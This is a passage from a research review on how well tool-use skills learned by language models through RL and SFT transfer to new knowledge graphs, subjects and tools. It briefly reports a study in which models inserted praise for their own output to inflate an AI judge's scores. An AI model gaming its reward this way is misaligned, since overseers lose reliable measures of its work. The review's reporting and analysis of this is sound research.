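One part of the training might make it harder for the model to move to another knowledge base. The reward for a correct attempt shrinks when it uses more calls than a threshold, which is set for each question set from the teacher's transcripts. After RL, correct answers on WebQSP took 2.28 calls on average instead of 2.68. Fewer calls are welcome on a familiar graph, but a model trained to make few calls on Freebase may stop exploring too early on a graph where it has to read more of the schema. Nobody has tested this. The prompt might help, because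 it requires the model to look at an entity's relations before choosing one, which makes sense on any graph.

### FoG: from Wikidata to Freebase

*Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained 3- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models to retrieve both an answer and the facts behind it. A large model wrote training questions from Wikidata. It started with a one-link question and then replaced a named entity with a description that required another lookup, up to twice. Each question was built from known triples, so it came with a list of supporting facts. The training used these and some existing questions, first for supervised fine-tuning and then for reinforcement learning. The Qwen models had seven commands. Four do the same work as KG-R1's, and the other three filter a set of entities or combine several sets.

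One example question is which airline operates the Embraer 195 and is based at an airport named after Margaret Kenyatta's father. The answer, Kenya Airways, rests on four links: her father is Jomo Kenyatta, the airport is named after him, the airline has its hub there, and it operates that aircraft. FoG found all four links in nine calls and answered correctly. PoG, a prompted system, also answered correctly, but it went from the aircraft to the airline in one step and stopped without checking the airport.

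An ordinary reward treats these runs alike. FoG's reward adds a term for evidence coverage:

coverage = supporting triples retrieved / all supporting triples.

The one-step run would receive the full reward for its answer but only 0.25 for coverage, compared with 1 for the nine-step run. The model gets no credit for a fact it remembers without retrieving. Each triple counts once, for the turn that first retrieves it. When the researchers rewarded every retrieval instead, the share of calls that re-retrieved a known supporting triple rose from 8.6% to 29.4%.

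On Wikidata the reward did what they intended. On GTSQA, SFT alone gave a coverage of 49.9%, RL without the coverage term 51.4%, and RL with it 58.6%. Hit@1 rose too, from 47.0 to 50.5, when the researchers added the coverage term. They then connected the 4B model to Freebase and tested it on WebQSP:

| System | Trained or developed on | WebQSP Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|
| FoG, SFT only | Wikidata | 71.6 |
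| FoG, SFT and RL | Wikidata | 77.2 |
| Think-on-Graph, prompted GPT-4 | Freebase, no training | 82.6 |
| KG-R1 | Freebase | 82.8 |
| RoG | Freebase | 85.7 |

FoG came within 5 to 9 points of methods built for Freebase, though Sun, Zhao and colleagues rightly call these reference points, since the underlying models differ. The table again has no result for the untrained model with the tool. *Search-on-Graph-R1* provides a substitute, because its second model was also a 4B Qwen3. With `Search`, that model scored 55.5 on WebQSP before training and 91.5 after training on WebQSP itself. By the share-recovered formula from the scoring section, FoG's Wikidata training recovered (77.2 − 55.5) / (91.5 − 55.5), or about 60%, of the gain from training on WebQSP directly. This figure is rough, since the two studies use different commands and score answers differently, but it suggests that much, but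 far from all, of the gain carried over.

The effect of RL is easier to judge, because the two FoG rows share a base model and a tool. RL added 5.6 points on Freebase, compared with 6.8 on WikiWebQuestions and 4.3 on GTSQA, both of which use Wikidata. So RL helped about as much on the new graph as on Wikidata, which is the best evidence of transfer in this group of studies.

This result isn't evidence for the researchers' explanation that the coverage reward taught the model to retrieve evidence under any schema. They measured coverage only on Wikidata questions. On Freebase they report correct answers, which a model can also get from memory, and an untrained Llama model scored 62.2 on WebQSP with no graph. They also didn't test RL without the coverage term on Freebase. On WikiWebQuestions, that simpler version already accounted for 4.3 of the 6.8 points. To support the claim, they would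 need to count supporting triples on WebQSP for all three versions.

The questions may be less new to the model than the graph is. WikiWebQuestions and WebQSP both derive from WebQuestions, an older collection of questions that real people asked, and FoG's training mixed synthetic questions with existing training questions. The researchers checked their synthetic questions for overlap with the Wikidata test sets but report no such check for WebQSP. Even if no test question appeared in training, the model had probably seen questions in a similar style.

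### Text search: new questions, same library

The same issue is easier to see in agents that search text. Search-R1, an influential system from 2025, learned by RL to send written queries to a search engine. Its developers trained it on two question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and also tested it on five others. For all seven, it searched the same copy of Wikipedia with the same search engine, and the sets overlap heavily in subject, with many questions about people, places and films. Good scores on the five other sets show that the model didn't depend on the wording or question style of its training sets, but they are little evidence of how it would do with a medical archive or a company's files. Search-R1's test is more like moving KG-R1 from WebQSP to SimpleQA than moving it to Wikidata.

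### How much of the transfer is the interface?

KG-R1 and FoG both query a new graph with commands they used thousands of times in training. Some of their apparent ability to transfer may therefore come from the server, which presents every graph in the same way.

RoG, one of the path-based retrievers in the previous section, lacks that help. It chooses relation names before it consults the graph, so it has to know the schema already. In KG-R1's transfer tests, RoG answered about a third of the questions correctly, roughly half as many as KG-R1. But it also did badly on the two question sets that use Freebase, the graph it was trained on, so the unfamiliar schema cannot be the only reason for its low score.

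The format in which a server returns results can substantially affect accuracy. KG-R1's server normally returns relations as a flat list. In one experiment, the developers grouped the same names into a tree, which halved the length of a sample response, and trained the model with that format. Hits@1 barely changed on WebQSP (84.3 to 83.1) but fell from 69.7 to 58.6 on CWQ, although the graph, commands and questions were the same. This 11-point loss from layout alone is about as large as many of the transfer effects researchers want to measure.

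Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, tested a harder version of the interface on CWQ. It had the same four commands, but entities appeared as codes such as `m.0d3k14`, and a failed call returned an empty list. KG-R1's server returns readable names where it has them, and its error messages explain why a call failed, for instance that the graph has no entity called "Barack Obamaa". The best of Sun and Kazakov's 7-billion-parameter models reached 40.0% exact match. KG-R1 with a model of the same size peaked at 68.7 Hits@1 before its training collapsed.

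It's tempting to put the whole gap down to names and error messages, but the two studies also differ in rewards, training data, scoring and the size of the graph that the model could search. Some of Sun and Kazakov's checks point away from a simple explanation:

- Replacing the model's chosen relation with a correct one in every call raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, and replacing the entity raised it by 0.4.
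- Under one reward, exact match fell from 39.5% to zero within 50 training steps. Readable error messages did not prevent this in either of two runs.
- GPT-4o, a 2024 model with no training on the task, wrote almost perfectly formatted calls but included the right answer for only 6.2% of 500 questions.

Valid calls carry over automatically with a common interface, but the last result shows that a model can make them and still fail almost completely. The trained models seem to have relied heavily on memory. The best one answered 40.0% of questions correctly, but only 5.8% of questions got a correct answer that contained an entity from the graph word for word. Sun and Kazakov didn't test any trained model on a second benchmark, so their study provides evidence about the interface but not about transfer.

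Four tests on Wikidata could separate the model's contribution from the server's without any new training. A researcher would test the Freebase-trained model and its untrained base model, first with the usual four commands and then with an unfamiliar tool, such as a single command that accepts a written query. If the trained model's lead disappeared with the unfamiliar tool, that would mean training had mainly taught it to operate KG-R1's server. If much of the lead remained, the model had learned something about searching graphs that doesn't depend on those four commands.

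## Does skill with code, APIs or other tools carry over to new subjects?

KG-R1 has to choose from different relations when it moves to a new graph, but a Python interpreter has no relations or schema to change. The same basic commands can be used to test a property of whole numbers or compute the pressure of a gas, so a model trained to use Python on mathematics needs no new commands for chemistry. Skill with Python should therefore carry over to new subjects more easily than skill with almost any other tool.

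### Python learned on mathematics alone

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to use Python on mathematics problems and nothing else. Their method, TGRL, applies RL directly, without example transcripts. The model writes its reasoning and its code in separate tagged blocks, and it finishes by calling a special `answer` tool. At first it could use up to five rounds per problem, and later ten. The reward has two parts:

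*R* = *R*(outcome) + *R*(format).

The outcome part is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The format part is +1 for valid calls, 0 for minor faults and −1 for a completely invalid format. The two parts are added, so a wrong answer with valid calls scores 0.

In two of their examples, the model turns the question into a condition that a program can check, a skill that might carry over to new subjects. To find the largest four-digit number with a certain property, it loops downwards from 9999 and stops at the first number that passes, 5694. For a chemistry question about a gas in equilibrium, it takes a value for the one unknown, computes three pressures from it and checks that they reproduce the constant given in the question.

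The researchers then tested the models on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), TheoremQA (questions that call for a theorem) and held-out questions from WebInstruct, which covers many subjects. SimpleTIR is another system that learned to use Python through RL on mathematics:

| 7B model | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tool | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 | 44.7 |
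| Untrained, with Python | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| SimpleTIR | 36.2 | 49.5 | 70.7 | 52.1 |
| TGRL | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 | 53.2 |

TGRL gains 8.5 points over the untrained model without Python and 14.5 points over the same model with Python. The larger gain includes recovering points that the untrained model lost when it was given Python. On MATH-500, its score fell from 51.9 to 18.0. Some of the 14.5 points also probably come from better formatting, because the model that began without instruction tuning got the format right only about 30% of the time at the start of RL and almost always by the end.

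Both figures are also uncertain because the untrained rows may not show TGRL's exact starting point. The paper describes those rows as the instruct version of Qwen2.5, which its developers had tuned to follow requests, but TGRL starts from the version without that tuning.

### Was it the tool or the mathematics?

Chen and colleagues' results table leaves out the most important comparison, which is the same RL without Python. Ma and colleagues ran the equivalent control for their image-cropping tool and credited most of the improvement to practice on the questions, not to the tool. One figure in Chen and colleagues' paper compares results "with and without tool RL training", but "without" could mean RL without the tool or no RL at all.

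The scores by subject also don't settle whether skill with Python carries over. On WebInstruct, Chen and colleagues report 82.3% in physics and 80.8% in both biology and philosophy. Python is plainly useful in physics, but it is hard to see how it helps in philosophy. If scores rose as much in philosophy as in physics, something other than skill with Python must have carried over.

Learning to use the tool well on mathematics also didn't guarantee transfer. A version of TGRL without the two-part reward scored 37.5 on the mathematics competition AIME 2024, compared with 1.7 for the untrained model with Python. On WebInstruct, the same version scored 60.2, no better than the untrained model without a tool.

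Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, get closer to an answer. They started from Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters that already reasoned at length. They first used SFT to train them on transcripts from a larger model, using problems that the larger model solved much more often with Python than without. They then used RL on harder problems, with a reward based only on the answer. All the training problems were mathematical. They called the resulting models TRICE-4B and TRICE-30B.

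For mathematics, the researchers tested the trained models with and without Python. Without Python, the smaller model's average over five benchmarks rose from 58.2 before training to 61.7 after it. With Python, the trained model averaged 72.2. So 3.5 points of the 14.0-point gain appeared without Python, and the other 10.5 depended on it. The larger model gained 5.7 points without Python and another 9.1 with it. Most of the gain on mathematics therefore depended on the tool, unlike in the study of image cropping.

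For other subjects they compared only the untrained models without Python and the trained models with it:

| Test | 4B, untrained | TRICE-4B | 30B, untrained | TRICE-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience (scientific computation) | 27.5 | 42.0 | 44.9 | 53.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science knowledge) | 64.4 | 68.8 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.4 | 55.6 | 61.5 | 73.2 |

These gains can't be divided between the tool and the training because the comparison lacks scores for the trained models without Python and the untrained models with it. The untrained models might well have done worse with Python. On BeyondAIME, a hard mathematics set, offering Python lowered the untrained 30B model's score from 66.0 to 58.0, even though the model made almost no calls to it.

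The differences between the tests are more informative than the size of any one gain. Scores rose more on FrontierScience, which requires calculation, than on GPQA-Diamond, which mostly requires knowledge. Similarly, TGRL's 7B model beat the untrained model without Python by only 3.2 points on GPQA, compared with 8.9 on TheoremQA and 13.2 on WebInstruct. The models may have learned to use Python for calculations, but the pattern would also fit if they had simply become better at quantitative reasoning. LiveCodeBench provides little evidence about new subjects, because a model that practises with Python on mathematics is also practising programming.

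### From Python to search

In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) tested models on new tools as well as new subjects. They trained small Qwen models on mathematics, using tools that run as Python code, then tested them on questions that require searching and on BFCL, a broad benchmark of function calls.

The reward is a weighted sum of three yes-or-no marks. The model earns one for a right answer, one for using the same *set* of tools as a much larger teacher model, and one if every call ran without an error. If the teacher used tool A and then tool B, a model that used B, A and B again still earns the second mark.

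| Model | Training | Mathematics | Search questions | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 21.3 | 14.1 | 26.4 |
| | RL, reward for the answer only | 26.1 | 18.9 | 32.9 |
| | MENTOR | 28.6 | 20.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 39.1 | 31.8 | 41.4 |
| | RL, reward for the answer only | 45.2 | 34.8 | 42.8 |
| | MENTOR | 48.3 | 35.4 | 43.4 |

The untrained models had the same tools as the trained ones, so access to tools doesn't explain the held-out gains. Qwen2.5-7B's gains were unusually even, at 6.7 points on search, 7.1 on BFCL and 7.3 on mathematics. Most of the improvement came from ordinary RL, and the special reward added 1.8 points on search and 0.6 on BFCL.

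The newer Qwen3-8B gained more on mathematics (9.1) but only 3.6 on search and 2.0 on BFCL. ToolMaster's advantage also shrank when its developers moved from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. A likely reason is that newer models already have much of the general tool-use skill that such training provides, though two pairs of models are too few to establish that.

One of Choi and colleagues' side experiments can serve as a control for learning the call format. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching the teacher's tools and making valid calls, but not for right answers. It scored 26.9 on BFCL and 14.0 on search, about the same as the untrained model. Training carried over to these tests only when it also rewarded the models for solving the problem.

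### A skill vector from film APIs

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, treat a skill as something one can literally copy from one model to another. Their method, PaST, works on the model's weights. With film APIs as the source and weather APIs as the target, it goes like this:

1. Fine-tune a base model on the documents of the film APIs, which gives the weights θ(film, SFT).
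2. Train that model with RL on film requests, which gives θ(film, RL).
3. Subtract: *v* = θ(film, RL) − θ(film, SFT). This list of differences, one for each weight, is the "skill vector".
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the documents of the weather APIs, which gives θ(weather, SFT).
5. Add: θ(final) = θ(weather, SFT) + *v*.

If RL on films moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the vector contains 0.03 for that weight. If the same weight is 0.47 in the weather copy, adding the vector raises it to 0.50.

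The tests used ToolBench's APIs but were unusually demanding, because the model saw only the APIs' names and had to recall their parameters from its weights. During RL, another language model simulated the film APIs' responses. The reward was 0.1 for each successful call, -0.1 for each failed call, and -0.2 for each malformed or invented call. The model also received 0.2 for finishing by itself, -0.5 for running out of its five turns, and up to 1 for resolving the request.

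With the film vector, average success over 20 other categories rose from 21.9% to 32.2%, and every category improved. One request was for download links from a private Instagram account. Without the vector, the model received an error, then called a nonexistent API named `newapi` and tried tools for TikTok and YouTube. With the vector, it replied that the account was private and that its owner would have to make it public.

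The model had studied the documents of all the target APIs in SFT, so the 20 categories were unseen only in RL. In the film-to-medicine example, this would be like letting the model memorise the medical schema before the test. This setup is realistic for a company that has documents for its tools but can't afford RL for each of them. However, it doesn't show that a model can pick up unfamiliar APIs from practice in other domains alone.

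The figures for single categories are also very uncertain. The 20 categories have 189 test requests in total, but 44 are in one category, and ten categories have seven or fewer. The rise from 0% to 11.1% for text messaging is one success in nine attempts, three on each of three requests. If the vector had no effect, the chance of improvement in all 20 categories would be about one in a million, so the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt. But all 20 results depend on the same vector from the same RL run, and a few simple habits, such as finishing in time and not inventing API names, could raise scores in every category. Testing a second vector, from RL that rewarded only those habits, would show how much the first one contains beyond them.

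Tang and colleagues compared their shortcut with direct training, but on questions about long documents, not on APIs. SFT on the target documents gave 32.9% accuracy, adding a vector from other documents gave 44.6%, and 100 steps of RL on the target documents gave 46.2%. The vector therefore achieved 88% of direct RL's gain over SFT.

### Do perpendicular changes mean separate abilities?

Tang and colleagues argue that the vector carries over because knowledge and skill occupy separate parts of the model. Their evidence is the angle between two changes to the weights. If *A* is the change from SFT and *B* the change from RL, both written as long lists of numbers, then

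cosine = (*A* · *B*) / (|*A*| |*B*|).

A cosine of 1 means that the changes point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. These are the averages for the experiments on long documents:

| Changes compared | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL on the same documents | −0.0018 | 90.1° |
| SFT on two different sets of documents | 0.031 | 88.2° |
| RL on two different sets of documents | 0.026 | 88.5° |

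The researchers stress that two changes of the same kind overlap more than ten times as much as SFT and RL do. That difference is real, because a cosine of 0.026 is far above the roughly 0.0003 typical of two random directions in a matrix of ten million numbers.

However, two RL changes are also only a degree and a half from perpendicular to each other. If a cosine near zero showed that two changes hold separate abilities, the skill learned on one set of documents would be separate from the same skill learned on another, and there would be little reason to expect it to carry over.

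The comparison also doesn't separate what the model learned from how it learned it, because SFT always taught the documents and RL always taught their use. Tang and colleagues themselves call the near-zero cosine a property of the two training regimes. To test their claim about knowledge and skill, they could teach the skill through SFT on good transcripts. If the resulting change to the model overlapped with the change from SFT on documents as much as the changes from two sets of documents overlap with each other, the near-zero cosine would reflect the training method.

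Perpendicular changes also aren't necessarily independent. Suppose two perpendicular changes raise different quantities, *a* and *b*, and a later layer multiplies them. The effect of each change then depends on the other. Tang and colleagues prove that the two signals don't overlap, but only on average, for the direct output of a single layer, and assuming that inputs spread evenly in all directions.

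Their own results show such a dependence. Adding the vector after SFT on the target documents gave 44.6%, while adding it before SFT gave 36.5%. If the two changes were independent, the order would make little difference. The better evidence for a portable skill is that adding the vector works. This supports the claim that some of what RL taught is reusable, which is weaker than the claim that knowledge and skill are separate.

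### Visual tools bring gains and losses together

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVisTool*, report one of the few complete transfer tables for a shared set of tools. The tools let a model crop, enlarge and enhance parts of an image, or render a web page from code. The five tasks are reading charts, reading tables, locating a small target on a computer screen (GUI grounding), finding a detail in an image (visual search) and writing the code for a pictured web page. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on one task at a time, with SFT only. The changes below are in points, relative to the untrained model with the same tools, and the held-in gains are in bold:

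| Trained on | Charts | Screen targets | Tables | Visual search | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | **+18.2** | −2.6 | +10.3 | +5.6 | −5.5 |
| Screen targets | +13.0 | **+11.5** | +11.9 | +14.1 | −2.9 |
| Tables | +17.3 | −4.3 | **+12.1** | +7.1 | −2.8 |
| Visual search | +17.3 | −1.5 | +14.1 | **+18.6** | −20.4 |
| Web pages | +13.2 | −6.6 | +11.7 | +3.5 | **+2.6** |

Whether training on another task helped or hurt depended entirely on the test. Scores on charts, tables and visual search improved after every kind of training, while scores on screen targets and web pages fell after every kind except training on that same task.

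Training on another task improved chart scores by 71% to 95% as much as training on charts did. Training on visual search improved table scores more than training on tables did. Much of what the model learned was therefore not specific to the task it trained on. But some of the gain on charts only made up for an earlier loss. Giving the untrained model the tools had lowered its chart score from 34.6 to 28.4, and any training that got the model used to the tools would recover those points.

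Practice with screen targets raised visual search scores by 14.1 points, a gain that Xiang and colleagues highlight. Although the subjects differ, both tasks reward zooming in on a likely region step by step and checking what is there, and the researchers had guided the teacher model towards that same procedure for both. Yet practice with visual search did not improve scores on screen targets. That test requires a point inside a tiny box, so a model that finds the right button but gives slightly wrong coordinates gets no marks. There are only 117 screen questions, so any single loss in that column could be chance, although all four results are losses.

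The largest loss is on web pages, where the model's score fell from 42.0 to 21.6 after training on visual search. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the model repeatedly cropping small regions, which suits a search for one detail but not a task that needs the whole page. Their explanation is plausible, and one could test it by counting or capping the crops. The model still gained 2.4 points on average across the four held-out tasks, so the loss doesn't show in the mean alone.

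Training one model on all five tasks removed the conflict. It scored 45.5 on web pages and 59.4 on visual search. The researchers also trained a model on the same questions with transcripts that used no tools, a control that TGRL lacks. That model did worse than every version trained with tools.

### When a tool habit does harm

As with cropping, a model can carry over the habit of writing code to a setting where it doesn't help. Cheng and colleagues trained a 4B model with SFT on Python transcripts alone, and its score on BeyondAIME without Python fell from 54.3 to 34.1. The model wrote programs in its reasoning, made up their output and tried to build on it, and 44% of its attempts hit the length limit. Adding transcripts without tools to the training data raised the score to 49.0. After the whole recipe, including RL, it was 58.5.

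A model can also learn to avoid tools. Choi and colleagues trained one version of their 7B model with rewards for right answers and error-free tool calls, but not for using the teacher's tools. It scored slightly better on mathematics than the version rewarded for answers alone, but on search questions it scored 8.6, compared with 14.1 for the untrained model. A model can avoid faulty calls by making none, and it can often solve mathematics problems that way, but on search questions it may have to rely on memory alone. This can't fully explain the low search score, because the version rewarded for answers alone also used tools less as training went on, yet scored 18.2 on search.

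Narrow specialists show the same pattern on a larger scale. Xiang and colleagues tested two visual agents, Thyme and DeepEyes V2, which they describe as trained on narrow data, each in its own tool environment. Both agents beat the plain Qwen2.5-VL-7B model on visual search, scoring 39.2 and 31.8 against its 28.3, but did worse on web pages, scoring 14.3 and 2.4 against its 23.1.

In each case, a model applied a habit that had helped in training to a task where the conditions for it no longer held. Held-out tests often don't reveal this problem because their designers choose tasks on which the tool is expected to help.

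### Predicting a tool's response is not using the tool

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to predict how a tool environment responds to an agent. The model receives the history of a session and the agent's next command, such as a request to copy a code repository, and writes what the terminal would print. It doesn't choose the command or use the result to answer anything.

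In one experiment the team applied RL to terminal sessions only. Another language model scored each prediction on five criteria, and a program checked some predictions exactly. The scores after about 100 steps were:

| Environment to predict | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (in training) | 32.8 | 47.0 | +14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | +11.5 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | +11.8 |
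| Tools connected through MCP, a common standard | 53.5 | 58.5 | +5.0 |

The team concludes that the model learned general facts about how environments respond to actions. It may have learned some, but practice with a terminal can hardly teach a model what a search engine will return for a given query. The gains also appeared within the first ten steps, in a model with no previous training in such predictions, which suggests that it quickly learned what the task required. Part of the improvement could even be skill at scoring well with the judge, because the test used the same five criteria as the reward. The team found models inserting praise for their own output to raise their scores, and took steps to prevent it.

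Prediction training may still help a model that later uses tools. The team separately reports that using it as a warm-up for agents, without any tool calls, raised scores by 9.0 points on BFCL and 11.3 on Claw-Eval, a test based on everyday digital work. A comparison with the same amount of RL on another reasoning task would help show whether the gains came from prediction in particular.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* gives more direct evidence about tool use, from an experiment in which the predicting model acted as a search engine. It simulated invented worlds, whose facts no agent could remember, and a separate agent was trained to search them. On WideSearch, which requires collecting facts from the real web, that agent's F1 rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 after training with a live search engine. The simulated search previews deliberately left out the full answer, and the agent went from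 opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4. With the live engine, whose previews often sufficed, the number fell to 1.5. The simulated training thus also produced a habit, opening more pages, which suited WideSearch.

### What changed between training and test

The studies all speak of generalisation, but they changed different things:

| Study | Subject or task | Tool | Change in score | Did the untrained model have the tool? |
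|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 7B | New | Same | +8.5 or +14.5 | No for +8.5, yes for +14.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 4B | New | Same | +4.2 to +14.5 | No |
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | New | New | +6.7 and +7.1 | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | New to RL | New to RL, but studied in SFT | +10.3 | Yes, after SFT on its documents |
| Xiang and colleagues | New | Same | −20.4 to +17.3 | Yes |
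| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, terminal only | New environment to predict | None used | +5.0 to +11.8 | Does not apply |

The sizes of the gains aren't comparable across tests, but keeping the tool the same doesn't guarantee success, because the worst result in the table comes from a study that did so. It seems to matter more whether the new task benefits from the same way of using the tool. Chemistry problems benefit from the same "compute and check" routine as mathematics, and visual search benefits from the same zooming as finding targets on a screen, but reproducing a whole web page doesn't benefit from that zooming.

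None of these studies changed the subject and the tool separately for the same trained model. A follow-up could test Choi and colleagues' models on three tasks: chemistry problems with the familiar Python tools, mathematics problems with an unfamiliar algebra program, and the search questions, where both subject and tool are new. If the models did well on chemistry but not with the algebra program, they would have learned to operate particular tools. If they did well on both but failed at search, it would probably be because searching requires a different procedure from calculating.

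## Does the way a model is trained decide how far its skill carries?

Skills trained with RL carried over better than those trained with SFT in most of the OpenAgent tests, and RL helped FoG on an unfamiliar knowledge graph. Both results fit the 2025 slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". The small held-out gains in the five-environment matrix fit it less well. According to two replies, the slogan mostly reflects the data researchers have used for SFT.

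### The experiments behind the slogan

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. The first task is a card game in which the model must combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt states the new values. With a jack, a three, a two and an ace, for example, (10 + 2) × (3 − 1) works under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different equation, such as 11 × 2 + 3 − 1.

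In the second task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It moves with compass words such as "north" during training, but must use "left" or "slightly right" in the test. This resembles renaming a tool's commands, but is harder because the model must work out each turn from the direction it is facing.

The researchers gave the model some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computing. These are the scores under the new rules, in percent (for navigation, the share of correct steps):

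| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL also did better when only the appearance changed. Training with RL on routes in New York raised success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while training with SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

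Most of the gap in the table, however, comes from the damage SFT did. RL added 3 to 11 points, and its best score in the card game was still only 15%. Much of that gain also depended on feedback from a checking program, which told the model what was wrong with its answer and let it try again. RL improved the card score under the new rule by 6 points with up to ten checks per problem, but by only 0.5 points with one check.

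RL also needed some initial SFT. When Chu and colleagues skipped it, every RL run on the card game failed because the model's rambling answers never earned a useful reward. When they applied too much SFT first, RL could not restore performance under the new rule. The experiments therefore compare two ways of continuing training after a moderate amount of SFT.

### A prompt that never changes

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on small puzzles with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompt gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. They saw the same collapse, with success under the new names rising briefly during SFT and then falling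 to about zero.

To find out why, they tested following the instructions separately from solving the puzzle. They first counted how many responses used a permitted move, good or bad. At the start of SFT most responses did, but the share soon dropped. They then built a "fake" environment, where the prompt asked for numbers but the program accepted only the old words. The Qwen model solved 93% of these puzzles and the Llama model 90%. Both could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the sentence that named the moves. That sentence had been identical in every training example, so ignoring it had never hurt their results. The shopping agents probably kept sending `click` after its name changed to `press` for the same reason.

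The remedy was to draw four random words as the names of the moves in each training example. The researchers also tried training on written-out reasoning instead of bare answers. For the Qwen model on Sokoban, the percentages of puzzles solved were:

| Training | Original names | New names (mean of three sets) | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, bare answers, varied names | 91 | 88 | 9 |
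| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 58 | 28 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied names | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| RL | 90 | 67 | 10 |

Varied names solved the naming problem and nothing else. Harder puzzles needed the reasoning.

The card results limit the claim further. Varying the value of the face cards in training raised the Qwen model's score from 23% to 71% on a test where they all counted as 5. But under the 11-12-13 rule that Chu and colleagues used, its score rose only from 6% to 7%. That rule introduces numbers above 10 as well as a new instruction, so a fixed prompt can't be the whole explanation. With written-out reasoning, the model reached 86%.

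These experiments also don't compare SFT and RL fairly. The reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, a newer model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same tasks, and they kept only its correct solutions. The RL models in the comparison were not trained with varied names. On Sokoban, the reward gave full credit only for the move that a search program had chosen, so an equally good move earned almost nothing. After RL, the Llama model solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score across the tests, including the held-out ones, which can exaggerate transfer.

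### How many solution methods the data cover

The second reply concerns the amount and source of the SFT data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it without tools on twelve question sets from other fields. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, whether the solutions came from a larger model or from the RL-trained model itself.

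In such a comparison, RL learns from eight attempts at each problem and SFT from one solution. The researchers therefore enlarged the SFT data, first to match the number of *correct* attempts in the RL run. This took about 39,000 solutions and brought SFT close to RL. They then matched the number of *all* attempts, which took about 138,000 solutions, including some 98,000 with wrong answers, and SFT did about as well as RL. When 90% of the large set came from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger model, SFT did better. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers, surprisingly, helped because failed attempts still contain sound steps.

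They attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. Another model labelled the methods in each solution and found 138, most of them rare. The larger data sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those data sets used these methods more often and more successfully on questions outside mathematics.

But the researchers count a method as covered if it appears at least 100 times, so eight times as much data from the same source will bring more methods up to that count even if the mix stays the same. A better test would keep the data at 138,000 solutions and replace the solutions that use rare methods with ones that use common methods.

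Hou and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified case. Suppose each question has *K* valid methods, each tied to its own clue. Training questions contain all the clues, so any method works. A test question contains only one clue, so only one method works. Let *p* be a method's share of the SFT answers to its question. For large *K*:

- After RL, the chance of error is at most of the order of 1/*K*³, whichever clue the test presents.
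- After SFT, the same bound holds if every method that the test needs has *p* ≥ 1/log *K*.
- If every method that the test needs has *p* ≤ 1/*K*, the SFT model is right at most half the time.

In plain words, SFT carries over to methods that its data show often enough, and RL carries over to all of them.

This supports the slogan nearly as much as it qualifies it. A question's shares add up to 1, so at most log *K* of the *K* methods can each have a share of 1/log *K*, which is six methods out of 1,000. The theorem also concerns a method's share of the data. Collecting more solutions from the same source doesn't raise the expected share. It only makes a rare method more likely to appear at least once for a given question.

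The assumptions are strong. The model has a single attention layer, learns in a single step and already maps each clue to its answer. The SFT data have one dominant method per question. RL uses the exact expected reward, so training rewards every valid method, including those the model would almost never sample.

Real RL learns from a limited number of attempts. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analysed this case for a model that has to find paths through a fixed graph. If a valid path earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the loss that basic RL minimises is

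*L* = −Σ log *P*(attempt), summed over the correct attempts.

This is the same loss as SFT on the model's own correct attempts. RL has the advantage of sampling new attempts at every training step, and these can include paths that the original data lacked. SFT on a fixed set can only teach the model to reproduce how often each step follows the previous ones in that set.

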